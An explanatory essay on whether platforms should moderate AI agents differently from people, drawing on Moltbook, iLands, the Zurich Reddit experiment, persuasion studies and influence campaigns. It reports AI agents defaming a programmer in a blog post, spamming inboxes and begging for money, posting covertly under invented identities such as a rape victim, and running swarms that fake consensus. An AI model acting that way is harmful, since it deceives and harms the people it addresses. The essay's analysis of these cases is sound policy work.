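# Should content moderation rules differ when the speaker is an AI agent?

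## AI agents, their operators and the rules of online speech

Content moderation is how online services decide what people may post, who sees it and who may keep an account. Most of its rules date from when services could assume that either a person typed an account's posts or a simple script sent them on a timer. AI agents, which are programs built on the same models as chatbots, fit neither description. Since early 2026, people have deployed them in large numbers on social networks, code repositories and email, where they open accounts, argue, look for paid work and contest suspensions. iLands, a company that hosts such agents, counted 77,508 active ones on 23 October 2026, of which 5,210 had posted or otherwise acted on X. Platforms, legislators and courts now have to decide whether the rules for human speakers should apply to these accounts unchanged.

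### How an agent comes to post

A language model on its own produces text when someone sends it text, and then stops. An AI agent is software built on such a model that pursues a goal over many steps and acts through tools or accounts without a person approving each step. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define an agent more broadly, as any software system that contains an AI model and acts within some environment. They define autonomy separately, as the extent to which the developer designed the system to run without its user. They see this as a design choice that doesn't depend on how capable the agent is, so even a very capable agent can be designed to ask its user before every click.

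OpenClaw, a free and open-source program, illustrates the parts of an AI agent. A person installs it on a computer, connects it to one or more models, such as Claude, GPT or Gemini, and writes standing instructions in ordinary English. One file, SOUL.md, sets the agent's character and opinions, and others hold its memory and recurring tasks. Files called skills explain how to use particular tools or websites. The agent also needs login details for the accounts it will use.

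The last part is a scheduler, which starts the model at fixed intervals without a prompt from anyone. In the version OpenClaw documented in spring 2026, this was called the "heartbeat". Every 30 minutes, by default, the program instructed the model to read a checklist, follow it strictly, and answer with a set code word if nothing needed attention. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*, an ordinary scheduled job named "Proactive check" now does the same work, still every 30 minutes. As installed, this check reports privately to the owner. The agent posts publicly when the owner, or a skill the owner has added, puts posting on the checklist.

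Moltbook, a forum for agents that opened in January 2026, relied on this. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) collected 1.3 million posts from it for *Form Without Function* and traced how they came about. The Moltbook skill adds a line to the agent's checklist that makes it download a second checklist from Moltbook's server every half hour and work through it, reading the feed and perhaps commenting or posting. The platform was therefore writing part of its users' instructions, and the researchers could watch what happened when it changed them. Posting limits and content filters altered behaviour at once, but encouragement to upvote good posts or stay on topic did nothing until it became an explicit step in the checklist. A social network built for people can limit posting on any account, but it usually cannot write to an agent's checklist, so it cannot count on changing behaviour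 that way.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether a person is watching while all this runs. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to infer it from timing. An agent on a schedule should post at even intervals, and a person who steps in should break the rhythm, so for each account Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the mean gap. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were regular (a ratio below 0.5), which Li reads as autonomous. Another 54.8% were irregular (above 1), which Li reads as human-influenced, and the rest fell in between. The 15.3% is probably too low, because an agent that wakes on schedule but posts on a random one in ten of its wake-ups would score about 0.95 with no human help. The same paper cites a firmer number from the security firm Wiz, which found about 17,000 human accounts behind the 1.5 million agents that Moltbook claimed,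 an average of 88 each, which is too many for one person to read every post.

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun attacked a volunteer programmer in a blog post. Its anonymous operator described how it ran in a statement that appears in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, though nobody has been able to verify the account. According to the operator, the agent ran on a separate virtual machine with its own accounts and managed its own reminders to check for mentions and respond to them. It used models from several companies so that no single company saw everything. The operator claimed to have sent it only replies of five to ten words, such as "respond how you want".

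### Operator, model provider, software maker, platform, audience

The operator is the person or organisation that sets an agent running, gives it its instructions and can stop it. (Feng and colleagues instead use the word for a user who steers every step while the AI helps on request.) The model provider is the company or group that made the AI model. The maker of the agent software, which for OpenClaw is a loose community of programmers, supplies the scheduler, the file formats and the connections to tools. The platform is the service that hosts what others post and sets rules for it, whether that is Facebook or a server that one volunteer runs for a few hundred people. The audience is whoever reads the post, including anyone it is about.

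These parties differ in what they can see and control. The operator can read the agent's instructions, but the platform cannot. *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026) points out that on Moltbook the configuration files sit on the owner's private machine. *When Agents Talk* (2026) adds that some operators probably direct their agents precisely while others give them wide latitude, so a moderator who finds a spam post cannot tell whether someone ordered it. The model provider handles the text that passes through its model and can cut a customer off, but if an operator rotates between providers, each one sees only part of the agent's activity. The makers of an open-source program usually cannot shut down a copy on someone else's computer.

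*The bot that bit back* (2026), an essay from the Berlin research institute HIIG, says blame for an AI agent's post could fall on those who trained the model, those who deployed the agent or those who designed the setting in which it posted. It argues that as the system becomes more autonomous, it gets harder to trace its output to a particular actor.

### The measures moderators have

The Digital Services Act, the European Union's main law on online platforms, defines content moderation in a way that is useful outside Europe too. In the text from the Council of the EU, the term covers any activity, automated or not, by which a service detects and deals with material that is illegal or breaks its own terms. Some of the measures it names affect how easily others can find or see a post, while others affect whether the author can keep posting.

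Removal takes a post down, while a label leaves it up with a notice attached. Labeling need not depend on the author's honesty. Hutchinson (2026) reported in November, in *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels*, that X has been testing a way to detect and tag posts that may be AI-made. Demotion means showing a post or an account to fewer people without removing it. Instagram now recommends AI-generated influencer profiles less if they hide what they are, according to Clarke (2026) in *Instagram Cracks Down on AI Influencers That Pretend to Be Real*. A rate limit caps how often an account may post, comment or send messages. Suspension closes the account temporarily or permanently.

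Appeals, which let users ask a platform to review a decision, matter because moderators and their software make many mistakes about people. Executive Vice-President Virkkunen (2026), answering for the European Commission, said the Act's safeguards, including appeals, had led platforms to restore millions of items they had removed. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) describes Facebook and Instagram users who lost their accounts through automated errors and whose appeals often went to another automated system. Platforms would enforce any extra rule for agents through these same systems, and would mistakenly apply it to some people.

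### Content rules, account rules and law

Content rules, such as a ban on threats, limit what anyone may say, while account rules govern who may hold an account and how it may be used. In August 2026 the administrators of datasci.social, a volunteer-run server on the Mastodon network, added the account rule "Only human users". Szell (2026), who announced the rule, explained that attempted sign-ups by AI bots had risen by more than 1,000% within weeks, and conceded that the rule would not deter them.

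A rule is an account rule if the same words would break it when posted from one account but not from another. By that test, a duty to label AI material is an account rule, even though the label applies to a single post. Under the policy described in Hutchinson (2026), *Facebook expands AI disclosures*, Facebook limits the reach of unlabeled AI-generated content, but an identical picture taken with a camera would not need a label.

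Most written policy on AI has so far concerned content. Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, read the policies of 40 large social media platforms in spring 2025 and found that just over two-thirds explicitly addressed AI-generated content. They identified six themes, including labels, limits on earning money from AI material and the extension of existing content rules to it. None concerns who or what runs an account. Their term "AI-generated content" also covers work a person made with some AI help, so a rule for it can apply to many people who have never used an agent.

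A platform's terms are a contract with its users and can forbid legal content, such as nudity or off-topic posts, while the law applies regardless of the terms. It is mostly national law that defines which content is illegal. The Digital Services Act does not, as Virkkunen notes; it regulates how platforms respond to such content. The Act also defines the "recipient" of a service as a natural or legal person. Software is neither, so on a plain reading, an agent's operator holds the rights that the Act gives to users.

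### Four degrees of human involvement

"An AI posted it" can describe very different situations. Four examples from an imaginary dispute about rents are enough to illustrate most of the arguments about moderation.

1. The polished post. A tenant writes an angry post about her landlord and has an AI correct the grammar before she publishes it.
2. The approved draft. The secretary of a tenants' association has an AI draft a reply to every local news story about rents. He reads each draft and either posts it or throws it away.
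3. The goal-only agent. A campaigner tells an agent to win support for a rent cap, gives it an account and looks in once a week.
4. The unattributed agent. An account accuses a named landlord of fraud. An agent evidently runs it, and neither the landlord nor the platform can find out who set it going.

The tenant and the secretary are not using an agent in the sense defined above, because a person decides on every post. Platforms already distinguish between kinds of AI help in such cases. Gupta (2026) reports in *Seven platforms just agreed on one rule* that LinkedIn replaced a tool that rewrote members' posts with one that fixes grammar and leaves the writer's voice alone. The boundary between the secretary and the campaigner can blur. If the secretary starts to click "publish" on 200 drafts a day without reading them, he still formally approves each one, but in practice he has set a goal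 and left the AI to pursue it.

iLands offers a commercial version of the goal-only agent. Its founder, Kaixin Tang, explained the scheme in a post that Smith (2026), who writes the newsletter Tedium, copied in September. Each agent has a balance of tokens, at roughly 1,000 to the dollar, and uses them up by running. It starts with 3,000 to 10,000 and spends about 230 a day on average, so the opening balance lasts between two and six weeks unless the agent earns more. Tang listed creative work, services and tasks as ways to earn. What strangers noticed was the email. Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026) recounts half a dozen messages in two days from agents that offered to do the writer's research, and Koebler (2026), in *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide*, describes agents that did useless tasks and then begged for money. It is not obvious who the operator is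 here. Users create most of the agents, while the company hosts them, pays much of the computing cost and set the condition that they must earn.

The unattributed agent is a different sort of case because it is defined by what outsiders know. Its hidden operator may have forgotten about it or may be dictating every word.

Researchers have finer scales than this one, but they use terms in conflicting ways. Feng and colleagues name five levels after the user's role, and their "approver" steps in only when the agent gets stuck, which is far less than the secretary does. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions, also includes a scale on which the "consultant" is an AI system that acts only when a person calls on it. For Feng and colleagues, the consultant is the user, and the agent does most of the planning.

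### How an agent differs from a scripted bot

Automated accounts are much older than language models. A scripted bot follows steps that a programmer fixed in advance, such as reposting every headline from a news feed or replying to any message that contains a certain word. It repeats these steps, often very fast, and platforms wrote many of their bot rules around speed and repetition. *TRACE-Bot* (2026) describes how detection also began with hand-written rules, which covered account details and behaviour. Accounts that run on language models, however, write much as people do and adapt to whoever replies.

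Agents are also harder for websites to recognise as bots. *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026) examined agents that work through a real browser, reading the page and pausing before they act. Two of the more sophisticated detectors in the study, which classify visitors as human or bot, missed 39.1% and 34.5% of the agents. A simpler detector caught them all, but it relied on incidental signs such as the absence of scrolling, and a developer could presumably make an agent scroll. X has introduced a more direct check, which tests whether a human runs a suspect profile, as Hutchinson (2026) reported in October in *X adds liveness check to counter bots*.

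A small case from September 2026 shows how the wording of existing rules may not cover AI agents. jaz (2026), an administrator of the Mastodon server Toot Wales, described an agent that had tried to open an account there and then appealed against its suspension. The agent listed what the server's bot policy prohibited, including mirrored content, automated hashtag posting and unmonitored cross-posting, and argued that the account had done none of it. If it quoted the policy correctly, that was a reasonable point, because the policy had been written for scripts.

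Older rules still cover much of this behavior. Li found that four accounts on Moltbook, coordinated to within a second, had produced 32% of all comments. Their share fell to 0.5% after the platform intervened. Smith complained that the iLands emails ignored CAN-SPAM, a 2003 American law on commercial email.

### Three possible answers

A platform setting a policy on AI agents, or a legislature setting one for every platform, has three broad options. Suppose the campaigner's agent posts harsh but lawful criticism of a landlord.

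If the same rules apply to everyone, the agent's post stays up, as the tenant's would, and the account has the same posting limit as hers.

Under stricter rules for agents, the permitted content also differs. For instance, the platform might forbid agents to criticise private individuals by name. It would then remove the agent's post even though the tenant could publish the same sentence.

A platform can apply the same content rules to agents and people but different account rules. The same words are then as acceptable from the agent as from the tenant, but the agent's account may have to carry a label, keep to a lower posting limit or have a known operator on file, and the platform can demote or suspend it if it does not comply. The strictest version of this option is the rule that Szell announced, which bars agents regardless of what they would have posted.

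## The reasons for treating agents differently, and the objections

The five main arguments for giving agents different rules concern scale, deception, persuasive power, penalties and the interests of the speaker. Someone can accept one and reject the rest, and each supports only some of the rules that platforms might adopt. For instance, a good argument for limiting how much an agent posts may be no reason to restrict what it posts about.

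### Scale and cost

1. An agent can post and reply in volumes, and at a cost, that no person can match.
2. A flood of posts does harm even when each post is acceptable, because it buries other people's posts, exhausts moderators and can make one operator's view look like a crowd's.
3. Limits designed for people do not prevent such a flood. *Objection: a posting limit works the same way on everyone, so a platform can set one without asking who is typing.*
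4. So platforms should limit agents more tightly than people.

Agents are much cheaper than people. An average iLands agent uses about 23 cents' worth of tokens a day, though the company bears much of the real computing cost. At 15 dollars an hour, 23 cents would buy less than a minute of a person's time. Labour costs used to hold back organised campaigns. The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations* (2026) describes how older bot farms needed staff to run their fake accounts, whose repetitive patterns gave them away.

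The objection holds for single accounts. A cap of 50 posts a day would barely affect the tenant and would stop the crudest flooding. But an operator with 1,000 agents that each post ten times a day publishes 10,000 posts a day without breaking the cap. To do the same with people, the operator would have to hire as many staff as a small company has.

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) address this many-account case in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*. They define a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue shared aims while varying their tone, adapt to how people react, need little human oversight and can work across platforms. They see false consensus as the main danger. People adjust their opinions to what their peers seem to think, and a hundred accounts that appear independent influence them more than one does, even if a single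 operator runs them all. Platforms usually find coordinated accounts by looking for behaviour too similar to be a coincidence. The four Moltbook accounts that posted within a second of each other were found this way, but agents in a swarm could stagger their posts to avoid this.

So far this is mostly a forecast. Schroeder and colleagues present the harms as conditional, and their main historical example is a campaign that achieved little. Russia's Internet Research Agency ran fake Twitter accounts in 2016, but 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues think human labour limited that operation in ways AI could overcome, which is plausible but untested. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which deals with African countries, distinguishes true swarms, whose agents adapt and coordinate with some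 autonomy, from sets of invented personas that people still direct.

A lower posting cap on each agent account doesn't address the concern that one operator can run many accounts, because the operator can add more. The platform would have to count posts per operator, so it would need to know which accounts each operator runs.

### Deception about who is speaking

1. Readers assume that an account belongs to a person unless something tells them otherwise.
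2. They rely on this assumption when they give weight to a stranger's experience, or to the number of people who seem to agree. *Objection: a person who invents the experience misleads them just as badly, and people do this all the time.*
3. A platform may stop accounts from misleading readers about something they rely on.
4. So agents should have to disclose what they are.

The best-known real case comes from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments there from 34 accounts without telling anyone. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) describes the method. For each discussion, language models wrote sixteen candidate replies, another model picked a winner through a series of comparisons, and the system posted it after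 a random delay. In one version, a model first guessed the other user's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their old posts to tailor the reply to them.

The accounts also used invented identities, including those of a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Jaidka and Ahmed examined the 1,532 comments that Reddit allowed the moderators to release and found claims of personal identity in 42.9% of them.

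The researchers told the moderators about all this after the experiment had ended, and the moderators told the forum on 26 April 2025. The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, but its ethics commission held that the project had produced important insights at minimal risk. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the researchers then chose not to publish, and that the ethics committee planned stricter reviews that would include consulting online communities beforehand.

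Sara Gilbert, research director of the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, asked whether people on the forum could still trust that they weren't talking to bots. Losing that trust would harm the forum as a whole, even if nobody had been persuaded of anything false.

The case appears to support the objection. When Retraction Watch asked a moderator which Reddit rule the accounts had broken, the moderator cited the ban on misleading impersonation, which also applies to people. A man who posed as a rape victim to win an argument would break it too.

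The objection doesn't cover agents that never say whether they are AI, though. Readers may assume that a person wrote a post about rents by "cat_lover_82". They are right if the tenant wrote it and wrong if the campaigner's agent did, even though the post contains nothing false. A ban on false claims wouldn't apply to the agent's post, so the rules would need to require agents to disclose that they are AI, a duty that would have no point for the tenant.

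Having a person approve each post also matters less than one might expect. The Zurich researchers told the moderators that they had read every comment to make sure it was harmless. In that respect they were more like the secretary who approves drafts than the campaigner who looks in once a week, yet they still let the AI post as an invented rape victim.

### Persuasive power

1. In conversation, AI changes people's minds more effectively than people do.
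2. This advantage carries over to the places where agents post. *Objection: the experiments used long conversations that people had agreed to have and were paid for, which is not how anyone reads a feed.*
3. A platform may restrict a speaker for being unusually persuasive. *Objection: giving people good reasons does them no harm, and nobody makes a skilled debater speak less.*
4. So platforms should restrict how agents may argue with people, at least on political questions.

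The Zurich experiment is weak evidence for the first premise. Vice's *AI Chatbots Just Ran a Mind-Control Experiment on Reddit* reports that, according to a draft, the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones, measured by the "deltas" users award to comments that change their view. But the system posted the best of sixteen attempts and could invent a biography, while ordinary commenters mostly write one reply and may not be trying very hard. The figure doesn't separate the effect of AI from the effect of lying.

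Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran a much better test in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated it again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and participants did not learn which kind of partner they had. The AI moved opinion 8.2 points further than ordinary people did and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. It also beat elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points, although the debaters had chosen the topics and had about eight paid hours to prepare.

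In a separate experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence compared with a neutral chat, and one with a professional canvasser raised it by about 7 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come from speed and volume. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held it to roughly human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had since trained against it. Its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and the number of such claims predicted persuasion well for humans and AI alike. A platform could therefore remove much of the advantage by capping the length and speed of an AI's replies, without restricting what it argues. The AI would probably still be more persuasive than ordinary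 people, since the trained debaters it tied with moved opinion about twice as far as ordinary people did.

The evidence for the second premise has limits. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people and found them more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements, but these were survey experiments too. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that no such power has shown up outside studies, even though every campaign and intelligence agency can now use AI. This is some evidence against the premise, but anyone running a successful covert campaign would keep it secret.

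The objection to the third premise relies on a distinction between persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, and manipulation, which deceives them (Simon, 2026, *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*). The AI in these experiments was not clearly persuading people rather than manipulating them. Inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones, and participants mostly could not tell when their partner had made something up. This is a good reason to care about false claims, but it is not specific to AI. People also persuade with false claims, though an agent can make more of them in the same time.

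### Whether concealment makes persuasion more dangerous

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) found that a chatbot changed people's opinions far more by arguing openly than covertly. The experiment, with 3,160 participants, tested a version of an assumption behind many fears about AI persuasion, that it works best when people don't notice it. For eight weeks, some participants used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Others used an ordinary chatbot, and a third group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The covert chatbot shifted opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy, compared with 21 points for the open conversation. On the researchers' finer scale the gap is smaller,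 but the open conversation still had more than ten times the effect.

The covert chatbot's weak result suggests that concealment isn't what makes AI persuasive, but the experiment doesn't isolate concealment. The covert chatbot could argue only when its topic came up, so it may have done so for only a few minutes in eight weeks, while the open conversation was entirely about that topic. The safest reading is that a covert persuader achieves little if it has to keep quiet to avoid detection.

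The participants also knew they were using a chatbot. The chatbot hid its aim, whereas an undisclosed agent on a forum hides that it is an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies closer to the forum case. Participants all discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether morning or evening is better for exercise, with the same kind of AI, but some were told their partner was an AI and others that it was a person. Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less, apparently because they saw no point in trying to change its mind, and they were persuaded more. On that evidence, an agent may be less persuasive if it passes for human. But people may care more about who is speaking when the subject is abortion or war.

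Hiding what a speaker is trying to achieve may matter more than hiding that it is an AI. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that telling people about a chatbot's persuasive intent made it less persuasive.

So the claim that AI persuasion is dangerous because concealment makes its arguments more convincing loses most of its support. Concealment could still be dangerous for two other reasons. First, an agent that hides what it is may reach people who would have declined to talk to it, since, as Velez and colleagues point out, a chatbot can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. Second, a hundred agents can pass for a hundred citizens only if they stay hidden, however weak each one's arguments are, though neither experiment tested many agents acting together.

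The case for disclosure doesn't have to depend on showing that agents influence people. Someone who spends an hour arguing with an agent they mistook for a person has grounds for complaint even if their opinion doesn't change.

### Penalties that do not deter

1. Suspension deters people because it takes away things they cannot quickly replace, such as followers, a reputation or years of posts.
2. It does not deter an agent, because the operator can copy the agent's files and start again under a new name. *Objection: the operator can be deterred, and plenty of suspended people open new accounts too.*
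3. Where punishment after the event does not deter, rules have to work in advance.
4. So agents should have to meet conditions before they post, such as naming an operator to the platform.

The second premise is truer of some agents than of others. When a platform closes an agent account that has built up followers over a year, those followers are lost, just as a person's would be, and the operator may care a good deal. The premise fits best where accounts are disposable, as most spam accounts are.

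In the Zurich case, the bans on the 34 accounts came after the experiment was over and so prevented nothing. Pressure on the people behind the accounts, including a formal warning and Reddit's legal demands, did have an effect, and the paper ended up unpublished. But the moderators could complain to the university only because the researchers had come forward. Otherwise, the forum might never have known whom to complain about.

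That answers half of the objection. Operators can be deterred only if someone can find them, which is a reason to keep the operator's name on file, not to punish agents more severely. The point about people is harder to answer. A troll with a supply of email addresses is about as hard to deter as an agent, so a platform that asks agents for an operator's name because bans don't work has the same reason to ask the troll for one. The difference is how many accounts one operator can replace in an afternoon, so the argument about penalties depends on the one about scale.

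Rules that work in advance do seem to suit agents, as the immediate effect of Moltbook's posting limits suggests.

### Removal that wrongs nobody

1. When a platform removes a person's post without good reason, it wrongs that person, who had something to say and a claim to be heard.
2. An agent has no such claim. *Objection: the operator may have one, and readers may have an interest in the post.*
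3. A platform needs less reason to remove a post when removing it wrongs nobody.
4. So platforms may hold agents' posts to a stricter standard.

This is the only one of the five that bears directly on what agents may post. It assumes that today's AI systems have no interests of their own that a removal could harm, which some philosophers would dispute.

The objection is still strong. If a platform deletes the campaigner's posts about the rent cap, the campaigner loses a way of being heard. Schroeder and colleagues, who want strict measures against swarms, accept that openly disclosed AI tools could help people take part in public life when they lack the time or language skills to do so unaided. But a person's claim to be heard through a post weakens as their part in it shrinks. The secretary chose each reply, while the campaigner chose only a goal and may never have seen the post that the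 platform removed. Whether the law protects such posts as speech is a separate question. Readers also lose something if the post was true and useful, and that loss is the same whoever wrote it.

Mistakes make things worse for the argument, since people whom a platform has taken for agents can be wronged in the ordinary way.

Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that removing an agent's post does less harm than removing a person's, which is not a reason to remove it. The platform still has to say what is wrong with the post, and if it says the post is a threat or a lie, the existing rules already cover that.

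### The case for identical rules

The strongest opposing case doesn't deny that agents can do harm. It denies that their being agents is what makes the harm worth regulating.

1. The harm that a post or an account does depends on what it contains or does, not on what produced it.
2. People do all the same kinds of harm as agents, including spam, harassment, invented experts and fake crowds, and many agents do none of them.
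3. A rule aimed at agents therefore misses harmful people and restricts harmless agents. *Objection: some behaviour is harmless or harmful depending on who is behind it.*
4. Rules aimed at the behaviour itself have neither fault, so platforms should use those.

A false accusation of fraud drives away a landlord's tenants whether an agent or a neighbour wrote it. Applying the same rules to agents and people is also easier, because a moderator can see that an account sent 400 identical messages but often can't tell whether software sent them. And equal treatment gives a well-behaved agent less reason to pose as a person.

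Some of the people most worried about AI come close to this position. Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to look for coordination and false origins rather than judge whether posts are true, partly so that nobody has to be the arbiter of truth. OpenAI bans users who run covert influence operations. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) defines these operations, without mentioning AI, by whether the people behind them hide who they are or what they want.

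### Two influence campaigns from October 2026

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (8 October 2026) describes one Russian and one Iranian campaign that used ChatGPT. Both are good test cases because they involved AI, deception and politics.

The Russian operators ran a sham research organisation in Latin America, the Social Research Center, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region, according to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). It hired local staff who seem not to have known whom they worked for, and much of what it published was the staff's own research. The operators used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents and script audio recordings, and some of the false claims spread far enough to draw official denials. But they seem to have used ChatGPT mainly to write reports for their superiors, according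 to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and offered articles under their names to small and medium-sized outlets, which published or republished nearly 100 of them. The operators used ChatGPT to polish the articles, draft the pitches to editors, and write batches of social media comments in English and Persian. Hardly anyone liked or answered the comments.

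A rule for agent accounts would have had very little effect here. Antoniuk describes people who prompted a chatbot and then used the results themselves, so there may have been no agent account to label or limit. A rule for all AI-assisted writing would have covered the articles, but also the tenant who had her grammar corrected. A ban on false identities would cover all seven journalists and the research centre, whether or not AI was involved. OpenAI said the campaigns "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age".

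The results also weaken a simple version of the argument from scale. The comments were the part of the Iranian campaign that AI could multiply most easily, and they got the least attention. Stories in established media are hard to mass-produce because an editor has to decide to publish them, but NPR reports OpenAI's finding that campaigns that placed such stories seemed to reach more people than those that relied on fake social media accounts.

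Two cases can prove only so much. OpenAI sees only what people do with its own models, so a group that ran a swarm on freely downloadable models would not appear in its reports. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of such campaigns but leaves open whether they change public opinion. Still, the October cases show that a platform would have focused on the wrong problem if it had written special rules for agents and neglected its rules on false identity.

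### Where behaviour alone is not enough

The objection to identical rules is that the meaning of some behaviour depends on who is behind it. Suppose forty accounts object to a new housing development in the same week, each in its own words. If forty neighbours wrote the posts, this is ordinary politics and a platform should leave it alone, but if a rival of the developer runs all forty accounts, the same posts are a fraud on everyone who reads them. Schroeder and colleagues concede that it is hard to tell a malicious AI swarm from a genuine burst of public feeling, and they expect operators to train swarms to imitate genuine ones.

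A defender of identical rules can reply that the offence here is running many accounts while pretending to be many people, which is wrong for a person with forty accounts too. That seems correct as a statement of the rule. But a platform can't apply the rule by watching behaviour alone, because it has to find out who operates the accounts. Agents also make it cheap enough for almost anyone to run forty convincing accounts.

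### Different content or different accounts

A platform has different content rules for agents only if it bars an agent from posting something a person may post, even when the agent has met every condition on its account, including showing its label and having its operator on file. The five arguments provide very little support for such rules.

The argument from scale is about volume and hidden links between accounts, so it supports limits for each operator. The argument about penalties supports conditions at sign-up. Most of agents' measured advantage in persuasion came from the speed and length of their replies, so a platform that worries about persuasion can limit those instead of keeping agents out of politics.

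A ban on false claims of personal experience can have the same wording for everybody, although deception seems to call for at least one content rule specific to agents. The ban is easier to apply to a labelled agent because the moderator doesn't need to investigate anyone's past. A person who posts "I was assaulted at nineteen" may be telling the truth, but the claim is false when an agent posts it about itself.

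The remaining claim, that removal wrongs nobody, permits stricter content rules but gives no reason to adopt them. A reason is most likely to be found in the case of an unattributed agent that accuses a named landlord of fraud. Penalties don't reach the agent's operator, the landlord has nobody to answer or sue, and nobody has come forward who would be wronged by a removal. A platform could reasonably remove that post in response to a complaint that would not be enough to remove the tenant's.

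Even this exception is justified more by the operator being unknown than by the speaker being an AI, and most of the reason for it disappears once the platform knows who the operator is. It is also risky, because the person behind the agent may be a tenant with real evidence and a good reason to stay anonymous. A platform that can contact the account would do better to ask the operator to identify themselves confidentially before it decides whether the accusation stays up.

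## How platforms' rules for AI accounts differ from those for people

Platforms already have special rules for AI, though few of these rules mention agents. Most apply to AI-generated content, accounts that present an AI-generated person as their owner (AI personas), or accounts run by software. These often occur together, but not always.

| Account | AI-made content | AI persona | Run by software |
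|---|---|---|---|
| A retired teacher who makes pictures with an image generator and posts them by hand | Yes | No | No |
| An agency whose staff post as "Lena", a model who exists only in AI-generated photos | Yes | Yes | No |
| The campaigner's agent, which posts accurate rent figures under the campaign's name | Yes, but only text | No | Yes |
| A script that copies earthquake warnings from a government feed | No | No | Yes |

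A rule based on one column may not cover every account. A requirement to label realistic AI pictures applies to Lena but not to the campaigner's agent, which posts no pictures. A requirement to label bots applies to the agent and the earthquake script but not to Lena, because the agency's staff do all the posting. Only the last column identifies agents, and it also includes scripts that use no AI.

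### What 40 platforms had written by 2025

Gao and colleagues studied how 40 platforms handle AI-generated content. They took half of the platforms from an earlier study of moderation and half from a ranking of the 1,000 most popular websites. In May and June 2025 they scraped the platforms' terms, help pages and official blogs, collecting 2,518 pages. Two researchers checked each page for relevance and kept 361, from 29 platforms. Two of those platforms only described AI features, which left 27 with explicit rules or enforcement for AI-generated content. The researchers sorted the rules and enforcement into six approaches, and most platforms used several.

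| Approach | Platforms |
|---|---|
| Apply existing content rules to AI-generated content | 25 |
| Ask users to disclose it, or label it automatically | 18 |
| Help users recognise, filter or responsibly share it | 17 |
| Control what the platform's own AI tools produce | 14 |
| Limit how users earn money from it | 6 |
| Restrict posting or sharing it even if it breaks no other rule | 5 |

The most common policy was to treat AI-generated content like any other content. SoundCloud, for example, added the words "including through artificial intelligence" to its ban on impersonation. The 13 platforms that didn't mention AI-generated content do the same by default, since their general rules still apply.

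The five platforms in the last row come closest to having stricter content rules for AI, but two of them, Pixabay and SoundCloud, only make users responsible for holding the rights to what they generate. Medium accepts fully AI-generated articles but doesn't recommend them. Only two of the 40 platforms ban AI content outright: Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, and Yelp, where customers review businesses. Both bans apply to people who use AI as well as to agents. Yelp forbids using AI even to revise a review, so the tenant who had an AI correct her grammar would arguably break the rule if she did the same with a review of her landlord's company.

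Stack Overflow's main reason for banning AI-generated answers is that anyone who wanted one could already have asked an AI. Unlike the arguments about scale or deception, this one depends on what the site is for. It makes sense for a site that people visit to get expert answers, but it gives little reason for a ban on a site where they go to argue about politics.

Platforms treated undisclosed AI content more leniently than content that broke their other rules. Thirteen labelled AI-made content themselves if the user hadn't, and only five threatened further penalties for repeated failures to disclose. Only Pinterest and Vimeo described an appeal for people whose own work software had mislabelled as AI-made. Platforms also defined AI-generated content differently. TikTok counted any image, video or audio that machine learning had generated or modified, while the Japanese art site Pixiv counted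 only work in which AI did all or most of the production. A photo retouched with AI could therefore count as AI-generated on TikTok but not on Pixiv.

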